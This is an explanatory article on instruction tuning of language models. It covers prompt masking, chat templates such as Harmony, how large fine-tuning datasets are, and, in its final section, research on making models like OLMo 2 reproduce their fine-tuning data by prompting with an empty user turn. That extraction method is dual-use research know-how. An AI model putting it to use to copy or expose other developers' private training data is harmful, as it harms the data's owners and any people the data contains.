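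Whether a developer masks the prompt can depend on how they stored the data. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training program, explains that the program trains only on the completion by default if a record keeps prompt and completion in separate fields. If the record is a list of messages, the program trains on everything by default, including the user's words, according to its parameter list, *sft trainer*. Two developers could therefore give the same pairs to the same program and train on different tokens without noticing.

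The closing marker, in the last row of the table, matters because a model learns to stop by learning to produce it. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish model, describes masking "control tokens" as well as the user's instructions. If those tokens include the closing marker, this stage of training did not directly train the model to end its answers.

### Longer records

Many records start with a *system message*, which sets out the assistant's role or rules. The developer may write one for each example or have the software add the same one to all of them. In an example from PyTorch's *Instruct Datasets*, the stored row contains only "This are a cat" and its correction. The program adds the system message "You are an AI assistant", which it masks, and a request to correct the sentence.

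In a conversation with several turns, the developer can count every assistant message towards the loss or only the last. Counting them all gets more training out of each conversation, but it also trains the model on any poor early answers. For tool use, a record also needs a list of the available tools, the assistant's calls to them and the results. A developer would normally mask the results, like the user's words, because they come from a tool such as a search engine or calculator.

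Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the answer, usually between a pair of tags. One medical dataset in the Hugging Face manual stores the reasoning and the answer in separate columns, and the example code joins them into a single completion with tags around the reasoning. Templates differ in whether they keep earlier reasoning when the conversation continues. Qwen 3's template keeps some reasoning blocks and removes others as the conversation develops, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*.

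Training programs process sequences of a fixed maximum length, and short examples leave much of that space empty. *Packing* puts several examples into one sequence. Suppose the limit is 2,048 tokens and six examples have 1,200, 900, 700, 600, 400 and 140 tokens. If each example gets its own sequence, 68% of the space is padding. A method called best-fit decreasing takes the longest example first and puts each one into the fullest sequence that still has room. All six then fit into two sequences, with 4% of the space left over. A cruder method joins all the examples end to end and cuts at the limit, so a sequence can end partway through an answer and the next one can start with the rest. Unless the program keeps neighbouring examples apart, the model also trains on unrelated conversations as if they were continuous text.

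### Harmony, the format of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an unusually detailed description of Harmony, the format its gpt-oss models use. In the notes to its Harmony software, OpenAI warns that the models "will not work correctly" without it. Every message has one of five ranked roles, and if instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked role.

| Role | What the message contains |
|---|---|
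| System | The model's identity, the date, the end date of its knowledge, how hard to reason |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever built the product, and the functions the model may call |
| User | The user's request |
| Assistant | Reasoning, calls to tools, and answers |
| Tool | Results from a tool |

In OpenAI's sample prompt, the system message identifies the model as ChatGPT and sets reasoning to "high". The developer message contains an instruction to make every reply a riddle and defines two functions, one for the user's location and one for the weather. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The text ends just after the marker that opens an assistant message, and the model continues from there.

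Each assistant message also belongs to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for most function calls, or "final" for the answer. *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide, warns developers not to show users the analysis channel, because it doesn't meet the same safety standards as the final answer. The guide also lists the 36 token numbers in a complete reply to "What is 2 + 2?" Of these, 18 are reasoning, 10 are markers and labels, and 8 are the answer a user would see.

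To look up the weather, the model first reasons in the analysis channel. It then writes a commentary message that names the function, gives the city in a structured format, and ends with a marker reserved for function calls. The product runs the function and adds the result as a tool message, and the model continues. A second marker ends ordinary messages, and a third ends finished answers. The model produces the third marker, but the software replaces it with the second when the conversation continues. According to OpenAI's model card, the software should also delete the reasoning from earlier turns. In its third turn, the model therefore reads an edited version of its first two.

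Even OpenAI and its partners had trouble with these rules. In a discussion on the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, users found that the template supplied with the weights differed from the published guide. For instance, the template treated a message meant for the user as private reasoning. On another point, an OpenAI employee replied that the guide was wrong. The three sources for the exact text gpt-oss saw in training (the guide, the software and the template) did not agree.

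### What the format changes

A model can fail badly when prompted with an unfamiliar template. Menezes and colleagues asked an unfinished version of their model four factual questions, using Alpaca-style templates like the one it was trained on and three chat templates it had never seen. The model gave the tokens it wrote an average probability of 0.656 with the Alpaca-style templates and 0.347 with the others. With ChatML, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo. With the template of the Vicuna chatbot, it answered a question about the football club Flamengo by inventing a fan forum with visitors' comments. The tokenizer had no special tokens for these formats, so it split their markers into pieces of punctuation. The model and the test were both small, and the probabilities measure the model's confidence, not its accuracy. In an earlier test, five wordings in the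 Alpaca style all produced wrong answers.

The right template doesn't always help either. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding each model's own chat template lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. In one comparison in *The Powerless Noise* (2026), the template raised accuracy from 15% to 68% when the prompt held no reference documents, but cut it from 68% to 35% when the prompt held 14. The problem was partly a limit of 15 tokens per answer, which is enough for a model that gives only a name but not for one that replies in sentences. With the template and a limit of 100 tokens, Llama 3 scored 78% without documents and 81% with 14.

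The template also affects what a model says about itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, gave eight small open-weight models ten prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" and repeated each prompt ten times. Disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" appeared in 53% of replies with the chat template, 36% with the same weights and no template, and 12% from the matching base models. Claims to have feelings rose from 1% with the template to 15% without it. Instruction tuning thus made disclaimers more common in these models, and the template increased them further. An investigator who removes the template to get closer to the training data will see fewer of them.

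Templates also make replies more alike. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that models gave less varied responses with the full template than with a simple prompt, and that making the sampling more random did less to restore the variety. An outsider who samples a closed service repeatedly therefore sees only the narrower range. The paper also found that the template improved answers to a standard set of 805 questions, but a plain-language instruction with no special tokens improved them more.

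Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, replaced the usual prompt mask with two weights, one for prompt tokens and one for response tokens, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. They tried all 35 combinations in which the weights were not both zero on five models and three datasets, for a total of 525 fine-tuned models. The usual setting, with no weight on the prompt and full weight on the response, was never the best on average across five tests. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average, and often put some weight on the prompt and less than full weight on the response.

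That average overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the best of 35 settings using the same tests on which they report it. The gain was also uneven, falling below 5% in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. A smaller comparison in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) also found little difference. A model trained on 30,000 examples scored 39.4 with the loss on the whole text and 38.7 with the prompt masked. An outsider can't use differences this small to tell which setting was used, because they can't see how the same model would have scored under the other. More surprisingly, Chatterjee and colleagues found that training on the prompts alone often made a base model better at following instructions, so a model that follows instructions may not have learned to do so from example answers.

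*Broken Tokens?* (2025) examines why instruction-tuned models can cope with text cut into unusual tokens, such as "bread" split into single letters. Models trained with a plain question-and-answer layout coped as well as those trained with a full chat template. The ability seems to depend less on the exact markers than on learning that the prompt and the reply are separate turns, so an outsider couldn't use it to identify which template a developer used.

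Small changes in an instruction can reveal how much a model relies on set layouts. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), researchers told two models to answer 80 varied questions without commas, without the word "the" or without bullet points, and had GPT-4o compare the results with normal answers. The answers became 17% less comprehensive for Llama 3.1 8B and 40% less for Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper attributes this to the models having learned fixed layouts and few other ways to structure an answer. Consistent with this explanation, Llama's short answers to mathematics questions did not get worse. But a ban on commas makes any long answer harder to write, and a judge that favors bullet points would give answers without them lower scores. Anyone can run the test on a closed model because it needs only text, but it doesn't show where a model's dependence on layout came from.

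### Reading the format from outside

With open weights, an investigator can usually read the template, which is a short program in the tokenizer's files. It shows which roles the format supports, how tool calls look and how reasoning from earlier turns is handled. The template is strong evidence about the format, with some exceptions. The gpt-oss template contained mistakes. Menezes and colleagues' model was trained with a template, but its tokenizer files don't include one. Some Qwen base models do include one, so a template doesn't prove that a model has been through instruction tuning. A template also doesn't identify the developer, since anyone can borrow one. For example, the Hugging Face manual shows how to train a Qwen base model with the template of SmolLM3, an unrelated model.

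Weights also allow a test with no template at all. Since a pure base model often just continues a question, direct answers might seem to be a sign of instruction tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tried this on several base models with 500 mathematics questions. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers concluded that it was close to a pure base model. They then ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests:

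| Prompt format | Average score |
|---|---|
| No template | 38.2 |
| Qwen's template | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples first | 23.8 |
| Template from DeepSeek's R1 work | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers included questions and answers in the pre-training data, joined as plain text. Alibaba has said that it used question-answer pairs from a chat model to pre-train Qwen2.5-Math, which supports the idea but doesn't prove it. If they are right, a model can behave like an assistant, and even prefer a particular format, before anyone fine-tunes it.

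When only the output text is available, the most specific clue to the format is a stray marker. A user who greeted gpt-oss with "Hey" got back Harmony's channel markers and the model's reasoning about how to respond, according to a complaint titled *Has anyone found a solution to the wrong parsing from GPT-OSS models ?* Harmony is distinctive enough that such a leak would strongly suggest gpt-oss or a model built on it. ChatML markers are much weaker evidence of a model's origin because so many developers use them. A model can learn markers from its own fine-tuning, but also from web pages about chat templates or another model's unfiltered output. The leak is usually caused by a software fault, which the operator can fix without changing the model.

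Sometimes a model finishes its answer and then writes the user's next message. The developer may have trained on whole conversations without masking the user's turns, which is the default for message lists. It is equally possible that the software failed to stop the model in time. For example, the gpt-oss settings on Hugging Face left out the marker that ends a tool call, and one user reported that the model kept writing past it and went "off the rails". The behavior could also come from the base model's training text, which contains many interviews, forum threads and chat logs. The invented Flamengo forum probably came from that text.

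Where a model stops is ambiguous evidence of its training for similar reasons. A model that rambles may have seen too few closing markers in training, or its operator may have set the wrong closing marker. The Hugging Face manual warns developers about this second mistake with Qwen base models. Answers that end in mid-sentence could come from training examples cut short in packing, but a limit on reply length is more likely. An investigator can check by asking for answers of different lengths, since a length limit cuts them all off at about the same number of tokens, whatever the subject.

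The most common clue is a fixed opening or layout, such as a compliment on the question followed by three headed sections. This pattern may come from fine-tuning data, which may in turn reflect the habits of a teacher model. It may also come from preference training, if raters liked it, or from a hidden system prompt. An investigator can test for a hidden prompt by asking the same questions through the company's chatbot and its API, which often adds fewer instructions. If the pattern appears only in the chatbot, the instructions probably caused it. If it appears in both, training becomes a more likely cause, but the API may also add a hidden prompt. For example, Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* shows that the template for Qwen2 inserts "You are a helpful assistant" whenever the programmer supplies no system message.

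## How many examples are used, and how many are needed?

Published instruction-tuning sets range from under a thousand examples to several million, and sets at both extremes have produced good models. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether the extra examples are worth having. The question also matters to outsiders, who can infer the size of a dataset from a model's behaviour only if size affects behaviour.

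### Documented sizes

*Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, a newsletter survey, lists the main public datasets of early 2023. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of examples used in each stage of post-training for OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's 2024 models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the institute's counts for the instruct version of OLMo 3. Guha and colleagues list the sizes of several reasoning datasets alongside their own, OpenThoughts3, and *PLLuM* (2025) documents a family of Polish models.

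| Date | Dataset or model | Supervised examples | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | About 13,000 | |
| March 2023 | Alpaca | 52,000 | |
| March 2023 | Vicuna | 70,000 | |
| April 2023 | Dolly | 15,000 | |
| April 2023 | Evol-Instruct | 250,000 | |
| May 2023 | LIMA | 1,000 | About 750,000 tokens |
| 2023 | Tülu 2 | 326,000 | |
| 2024 | OLMo 2 | 939,000 | 378,000 preference examples; 29,900 reinforcement learning prompts |
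| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1-Distill models | 800,000 | |
| January 2025 | s1 | 1,000 | |
| February 2025 | LIMO | 817 | |
| 2025 | Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 8B | 3.9 million | Also used reinforcement learning |
| June 2025 | OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | |
| November 2025 | PLLuM | 57,940 | About 28 million tokens |
| November 2025 | OLMo 3 Instruct | 2.1 million | 150,000 preference pairs |
| November 2025 | OLMo 3 Think (7B) | 2.27 million | |
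| 2026 | Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 | 291,223 | |

LIMA, s1 and LIMO were experiments in using as little data as possible. For general-use models, the best-resourced open developers have moved from tens of thousands of examples to millions. Much of that growth comes from covering a wider range of tasks. The OLMo 3 Instruct set includes 302,406 examples based on WildChat, 227,579 on using tools and 186,345 on Python programming, but only 69 "hardcoded" ones.

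### Examples, tokens and passes

The number of examples is a poor guide to how much text a model learned from. Barbero and colleagues put OLMo 2's supervised training at about 1.3 billion tokens, which gives

1,300,000,000 / 939,000 ≈ 1,400 tokens per example

They don't specify whether the 1.3 billion tokens count the text once or once per pass through it. The figures in *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for searching OLMo's training data, suggest the latter. It reports 1.6 billion tokens in 1.7 million documents for all the post-training of the largest OLMo 2 model. If 1.3 billion of these belonged to the supervised set, the other 760,000 or so documents would average only 400 tokens, which seems too short because a preference example normally contains two full responses. If the 1.3 billion covers two passes, the supervised examples average about 690 tokens and the rest about 1,250,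 which is more plausible. The models' post-training data differed slightly, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Reasoning examples are much longer. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts3 and found that the reasoning averaged 11,600 tokens, compared with about 480 tokens per example in PLLuM. If the rest of OpenThoughts3 is similar, it holds about 14 billion tokens, more than ten times OLMo 2's total with only 28% more examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 37.5 billion tokens for SmolTalk2, a post-training collection from Hugging Face, and 45 billion for the post-training of the OLMo 3 family.

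Developers also go through the same data more than once. Each trip is a *pass*, or epoch. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, collected the published figures: two passes for OLMo 3, two or three for DeepSeek-R1, five for s1 and 15 for LIMO. The researchers behind *WildTrace* (2026) also made two passes when they trained an OLMo 3 base model on the institute's instruct set. The training program adjusts the parameters once per batch of examples, so

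updates = examples × passes / batch size

OpenThoughts3 has 1,200 times as many examples as LIMA, but training on it took only about 25 times as many updates. LIMA's 1,000 examples, at 15 passes and 32 examples per batch, come to about 470 updates. OpenThoughts3's 1.2 million, at five passes and 512 per batch, come to about 11,700, or fewer with packing.

### The case for a small set

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's largest LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 400 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a consistent, helpful style.

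Human raters then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 answers more closely and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

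They explained the result with their *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pre-training, and tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

Their follow-up experiments fit this idea. When they trained a smaller LLaMA model on growing samples of Stack Exchange, up to 16 times the original size, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers did not improve. Filtering the same source for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. LIMA's training data contained no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed 15 of 42 turns in a test. After the team retrained it with 30 dialogues added, it failed 1 of 46.

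LIMA is somewhat weaker than its headline figures suggest. Raters judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, so they preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. With 13 examples of refusal in its training data, LIMA responded safely to only 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Zhou and colleagues also concede that it was less robust than a commercial product.

In early 2025 two groups extended the argument from style to mathematics. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,000 questions paired with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, then picked 1,000 for difficulty, variety and clean formatting. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different selections and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question contest for strong high-school students.

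| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 selected | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The model trained on the full set answered one more AIME question correctly than the model trained on the selected thousand examples. Training took 394 GPU hours on the full set and seven on the thousand.

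In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on 817 problems they had filtered from tens of millions. This raised its average over ten tests from 49.9% to 72.8%, and it scored 57.1% on AIME. Training on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts set raised the average only to 58.3%, and training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of contest problems, lowered it to 32.3%. Ye and colleagues conclude that a model with enough mathematics from pre-training needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. *LIMR* (2025) makes a similar case for reinforcement learning, where training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

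These small counts exclude the examples Alibaba had already used to instruction-tune the Qwen model that both groups started from. The groups also needed large pools and strong models to find their few hundred problems, so a dataset of a thousand examples may take a lot of work to make even if training on it is quick.

### The case for a large set

The most direct reply to LIMA is that human preference is the wrong test. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on sets of increasing size, up to about 10,000 examples, and measured accuracy on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several facts. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

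P ∝ D^(1/b)

Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by 2^(1/b). With a hypothetical *b* of 5, a model at 40% would reach about 46% after one doubling and 53% after two. Each further percentage point takes more data than the last, but accuracy keeps rising, at least within the range tested. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The researchers also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had nearly levelled off after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

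They then trained one Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new problems of that kind, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, although it had the advantage of training on problems from the same collection as the test. When GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24%. A result based on preference can therefore hide a large gap in ability, though GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on the questions that need several facts.

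Guha and colleagues carried the argument to much larger sets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subsets of OpenThoughts3, and their results for two sizes show where the extra data went:

| Test | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 (programming) | 43.7% | 64.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| MATH500 | 89.0% | 90.0% |

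Training on twelve times as much data improved scores greatly in programming and hard mathematics, but very little on the other two tests. A developer who tested only on MATH500 would have seen little reason to use more than 100,000 examples.

They also found that, on the same 7B model, OpenThoughts3 outperformed two small sets, LIMO and a revised version of s1. Ye and colleagues had found the reverse, but they used a model more than four times the size and an earlier OpenThoughts set made by a different recipe, so neither result refutes the other. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their own thousand examples. They noted that DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME, and they left open whether 1,000 could ever match it.

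Smaller studies also mostly find that more examples help. In *Z1* (2025), a model trained on 107,000 reasoning examples scored 53.1, while one trained on a random 64,000 of them scored 50.1. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved steadily as the number of selected examples rose from 10,000 to 50,000.

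### More examples or more training?

Most of these experiments share a flaw. If the number of passes stays the same, a larger set also means more updates, so the model may improve because it trained for longer. Kopiczko and colleagues separated the two effects by fixing the total at 51,200 updates of one example each and varying how many distinct examples they used and how many passes they made. The data came from the reasoning set for OLMo 3, and the scores below are averages over two years of AIME and GPQA.

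| Examples | Passes | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6% | 25.4% |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% |
| 800 | 64 | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% |

Training OLMo 3 on 400 examples 128 times worked more than twice as well as training it on 51,200 examples once. After the 128 passes, the model could predict nearly every token of its training answers. One reason for the improvement is that repetition taught the model to end its answers. It finished only 24% of them within the 30,000-token limit after a single pass, but 89% after 32 passes.

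This doesn't show that 400 examples are enough, because the researchers never made several passes over the largest set, whereas open developers do. More examples helped if they were good. In a further experiment with 16 passes and solutions by a capable teacher model, quadrupling the examples from 400 to 1,600 raised the share of problems that the student solved at least once in several attempts from 55.0% to 66.6%. With a much weaker teacher and 32 passes, quadrupling the examples lowered that share from 54.0% to 49.5%.

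### What the number depends on

These findings may be compatible if the number of examples needed depends on what the base model can already do, how varied and good the examples are, and how the model is tested. The experiments support this explanation, but less clearly than its advocates suggest.

The clearest evidence that the base model matters comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained an older Qwen model of the same size on the same 817 problems. It scored 10.0% on AIME, while the newer model scored 57.1%. They attribute the gap to better mathematics and code in the newer model's pre-training, though the two models also had different instruction tuning, which may explain some of the gap. More data can partly make up for a weaker base model. After training on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 15.8% to 75.2% on an easier contest, though it still trailed Qwen. Strong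 base models can also benefit from more data. Raghavendra and colleagues found that the larger models in a family gained more from additional examples than the smaller ones did.

The quality of the examples matters, but their answers don't have to be correct. Muennighoff and colleagues graded only 53.6% of the answers in their selected thousand examples as correct. Kopiczko and colleagues found that a student model trained on solutions that ended in a wrong answer did about as well as one trained on correct solutions. They suggest that wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems, which may be more useful for training.

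The difficulty of the problems and the way the solutions are written seem to matter more than the number of examples. Ye and colleagues found that models trained on 500 hard problems scored 16 points higher on AIME than models trained on 500 easy ones. Training on solutions they had graded as well explained and carefully checked gave scores about 15 points higher than training on poor ones. The choice of teacher model also matters. Guha and colleagues report that training on the 1,000 s1 questions gave GPQA scores of 63.6% with DeepSeek-R1's answers, 59.6% with Gemini's and 51.5% with Claude 3.7's.

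The evidence on variety is mixed. Zhou and colleagues got better ratings from 2,000 Stack Exchange examples than from 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. But when Muennighoff and colleagues selected for variety alone, their model scored 26.7% on AIME, no better than before training. Guha and colleagues found that programming questions from the best two sources beat a mixture of 16 sources by about five points. Variety may help a general assistant more than a contest model, because a general assistant has to handle every kind of request.

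The choice of test can completely change the answer, as when GPT-4o preferred the less accurate mathematics model. Scores can also differ on the same exam. Muennighoff and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 26.7% on AIME 2024, while Ye and colleagues, who averaged 16 attempts per question, scored it at 16.5%. This gap of 10.2 percentage points is larger than many of the score differences under debate.

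Kopiczko and colleagues' results add a fourth factor to these three, the number of passes over the training data. A claim that some number of examples is "enough" means little unless it also states the number of passes.

### Choosing a size, and guessing one

For someone fine-tuning a model, the evidence suggests rough starting points.

| Purpose | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed answer format | About 100 | Format errors levelled off there in Raghavendra and colleagues' tests |
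| Better conversation over several turns | Tens, added to a general set | 30 dialogues in Zhou and colleagues' work |
| The general manner of an assistant | 1,000 to 2,000 | LIMA; its smaller version was more stable with at least 2,000 |
| Long reasoning in a model strong in mathematics | 400 to 3,000, with many passes | s1, LIMO and Kopiczko and colleagues |
| Higher accuracy in one skill | Thousands to over a million | Raghavendra and colleagues up to about 10,000; Guha and colleagues up to 1.2 million |
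| A general assistant with code, tools and reasoning | One to four million | Recent practice, not a tested minimum |

The last row has the weakest evidence because open developers rarely publish results from training without most of their data. They may be using more than they need. A cautious developer would start with a small dataset, try extra passes over it before collecting more, and measure the skill itself as well as how much people like the answers.

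The same findings make the size of a hidden fine-tuning set hard to guess. A model that has a polite tone, uses tidy headings and replies sensibly to follow-up questions could have been trained on a thousand examples or two million. Test scores don't help much either. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 51.3% on AIME 2024 in Guha and colleagues' comparison. LIMO, with 817 examples and a larger base model, scored 57.1%. Someone who didn't know which base models the developers had used could easily guess that LIMO had the larger fine-tuning set.

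Knowing the base model would narrow the range, but the investigator would also need to know how many passes the developer made over the data and whether someone else had already tuned the model. Without more specialised methods for estimating the size of the dataset, a guess of "about a million" for a new commercial assistant rests mostly on what open developers have published about their own models.

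## Can a model be made to repeat its fine-tuning data?

Someone with a model's weights can give the model a prompt that ends just after the marker that opens the user's turn. With no request to answer, an instruction-tuned model writes one itself, such as a question about sourdough or an algebra problem. Researchers have used this method to make new training sets cheaply and to look for the original fine-tuning data. It can recover the original data only if the model repeats prompts from it instead of inventing similar ones.

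### Why an empty turn produces a prompt

The marker that opens a user's turn normally appears only in post-training data, where a user's request always follows it. Given that marker, the model is therefore most likely to produce something a user might type.

This is a little surprising, because developers often mask the prompt, in which case training never directly rewards the model for predicting the user's words. Barbero and colleagues suggest a mechanism, though they call it speculation. Suppose a training step raises the probability of answer A to question Q. The step moves the parameters a small distance η in the direction that most increases log P(A | Q). Its effect on the question itself is roughly

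change in log P(Q) ≈ η × ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

∇ marks a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much each parameter affects the quantity after it. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, learning the answer also makes the question more likely. For example, if a model had two parameters and the gradients were (2, 1) and (1, −0.5), the total would be 1.5. With η = 0.1, log P(Q) would rise by 0.15, making the question about 16% more probable. Answers often repeat words from their questions, so the two gradients may often point in similar directions.

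### Magpie

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, turned this behaviour into a way of making datasets:

1. Give an instruction-tuned model its own template up to the point where the user's words would start, and let it write until it ends the turn.
2. Put the result into a complete user's turn, open the assistant's turn, and have the same model answer.
3. Repeat as often as needed, then filter the pairs for quality and repetition.

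Unlike Self-Instruct, the method needs no seed tasks. A system message can steer the model towards mathematics or Chinese, and opening another user turn after an answer makes the model write a follow-up question.

The researchers made 3 million prompt-and-answer pairs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version. Nearly all the computing time was spent generating the answers. On four GPUs, the smaller model took about an hour and a half to generate its 3 million prompts and another 50 hours to answer them. At the cloud prices of the time, the two sets would have cost about $360 and $1,100.

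Magpie then trained the Llama 3 8B base model on 300,000 filtered pairs from the larger model. In a test of 805 instructions, an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 25.1% of the time, adjusted for length. Meta's instruct version scored 22.9%, although Meta had used more than 10 million examples and preference training. On school mathematics problems, however, the Magpie model scored 47.9% and Meta's scored 71.7%. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the Magpie model's score to 63.1%.

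A dataset can be this useful even if none of its prompts were copied from the model's training data. Xu and colleagues guessed that the models retain "an implicit memorization of instruction distributions", but they could not check the prompts against Llama 3's training data because Meta has not published it.

### Searching OLMo 2's training data

Barbero and colleagues ran the check on OLMo 2, whose 939,000 supervised examples are public. They sampled a million texts from the 13-billion-parameter version, each time giving it only the start of the template. They embedded every sample and every training example, question and answer together, and matched each sample to the training example with the most similar embedding. They counted a sample as memorised if the similarity was above 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading matched pairs.

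Earlier studies of memorisation mostly compared strings of characters. A common measure counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

Changing "Strong white flour" to "Strong brown flour" takes five edits in 18 characters, so the pair has an edit similarity of 0.72. In one of the paper's examples, OLMo 2 wrote an arithmetic question that matched a training example except for the layout and four of the five answer options. That pair scored only 0.70 by edits, but 0.986 by embedding. At the usual edit threshold of 0.9, almost none of 100,000 samples counted as memorised. The researchers estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what the model reproduces.

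This tenfold figure compares two thresholds that nobody has calibrated against each other, so it depends on whether 0.95 is the right place to draw the line. Some of the paper's matched pairs show what different scores look like:

| Similarity | OLMo 2's text | Closest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | The price of saris listed at 400 rupees after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question, with mostly different answer options |
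| 0.97 | Round four numbers to the nearest power of 2 | Nearly the same instructions, with nine different numbers |
| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister |
| 0.94 | A pizza has 16 slices and 4 are left | A pizza has 24 slices and 8 are left |
| 0.90 | A student rents a car for a week | A photographer rents a car for six days |
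| 0.85 | The days between the start and end of a class project | The hours a professor spends reviewing projects |

The sari question is almost certainly a copy. In the rounding task, the model reproduced the instructions but made up new data. By 0.90, the two texts share only the type of problem.

The template brought the model's outputs closer to its fine-tuning data. Across 1,000 samples from each prompt, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892 when the prompt included the start of the user's turn and 0.857 when it held only the marker that begins a document. The two car-rental problems scored slightly higher than 0.892. Judging by these pairs, the average sample resembled a training example without copying it.

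The researchers also ran the search in reverse, finding the closest sample to each training example. Some examples had much closer matches than others, and these tended to exist in several versions or to resemble text from earlier stages of training. The method therefore recovers the dataset unevenly, and the model may have learned some of the recovered text before fine-tuning.

### Training another model on the extracted text

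Barbero and colleagues next fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. For comparison, they trained the same base model on the original dataset.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| MATH (contest problems) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
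| PopQA (facts) | 25.3% | 24.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 66.2% | 50.3% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 59.5% | 59.2% |

The model trained on the extracted set did well overall, though the set held only about 850 million tokens, compared with 1.3 billion in the original. The model's worst result was a 16-point drop on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. The researchers suspect that the source model rarely generated examples of that kind. The score on MATH also fell by almost a fifth.

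The experiment shows that someone can copy much of the benefit of a fine-tuning set without seeing it. It is weaker evidence that the extracted examples are the originals, because distillation also works with newly written examples, as Magpie's results show. The researchers also used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter and process the extracted text, which may have improved it.

### Prompts from reinforcement learning

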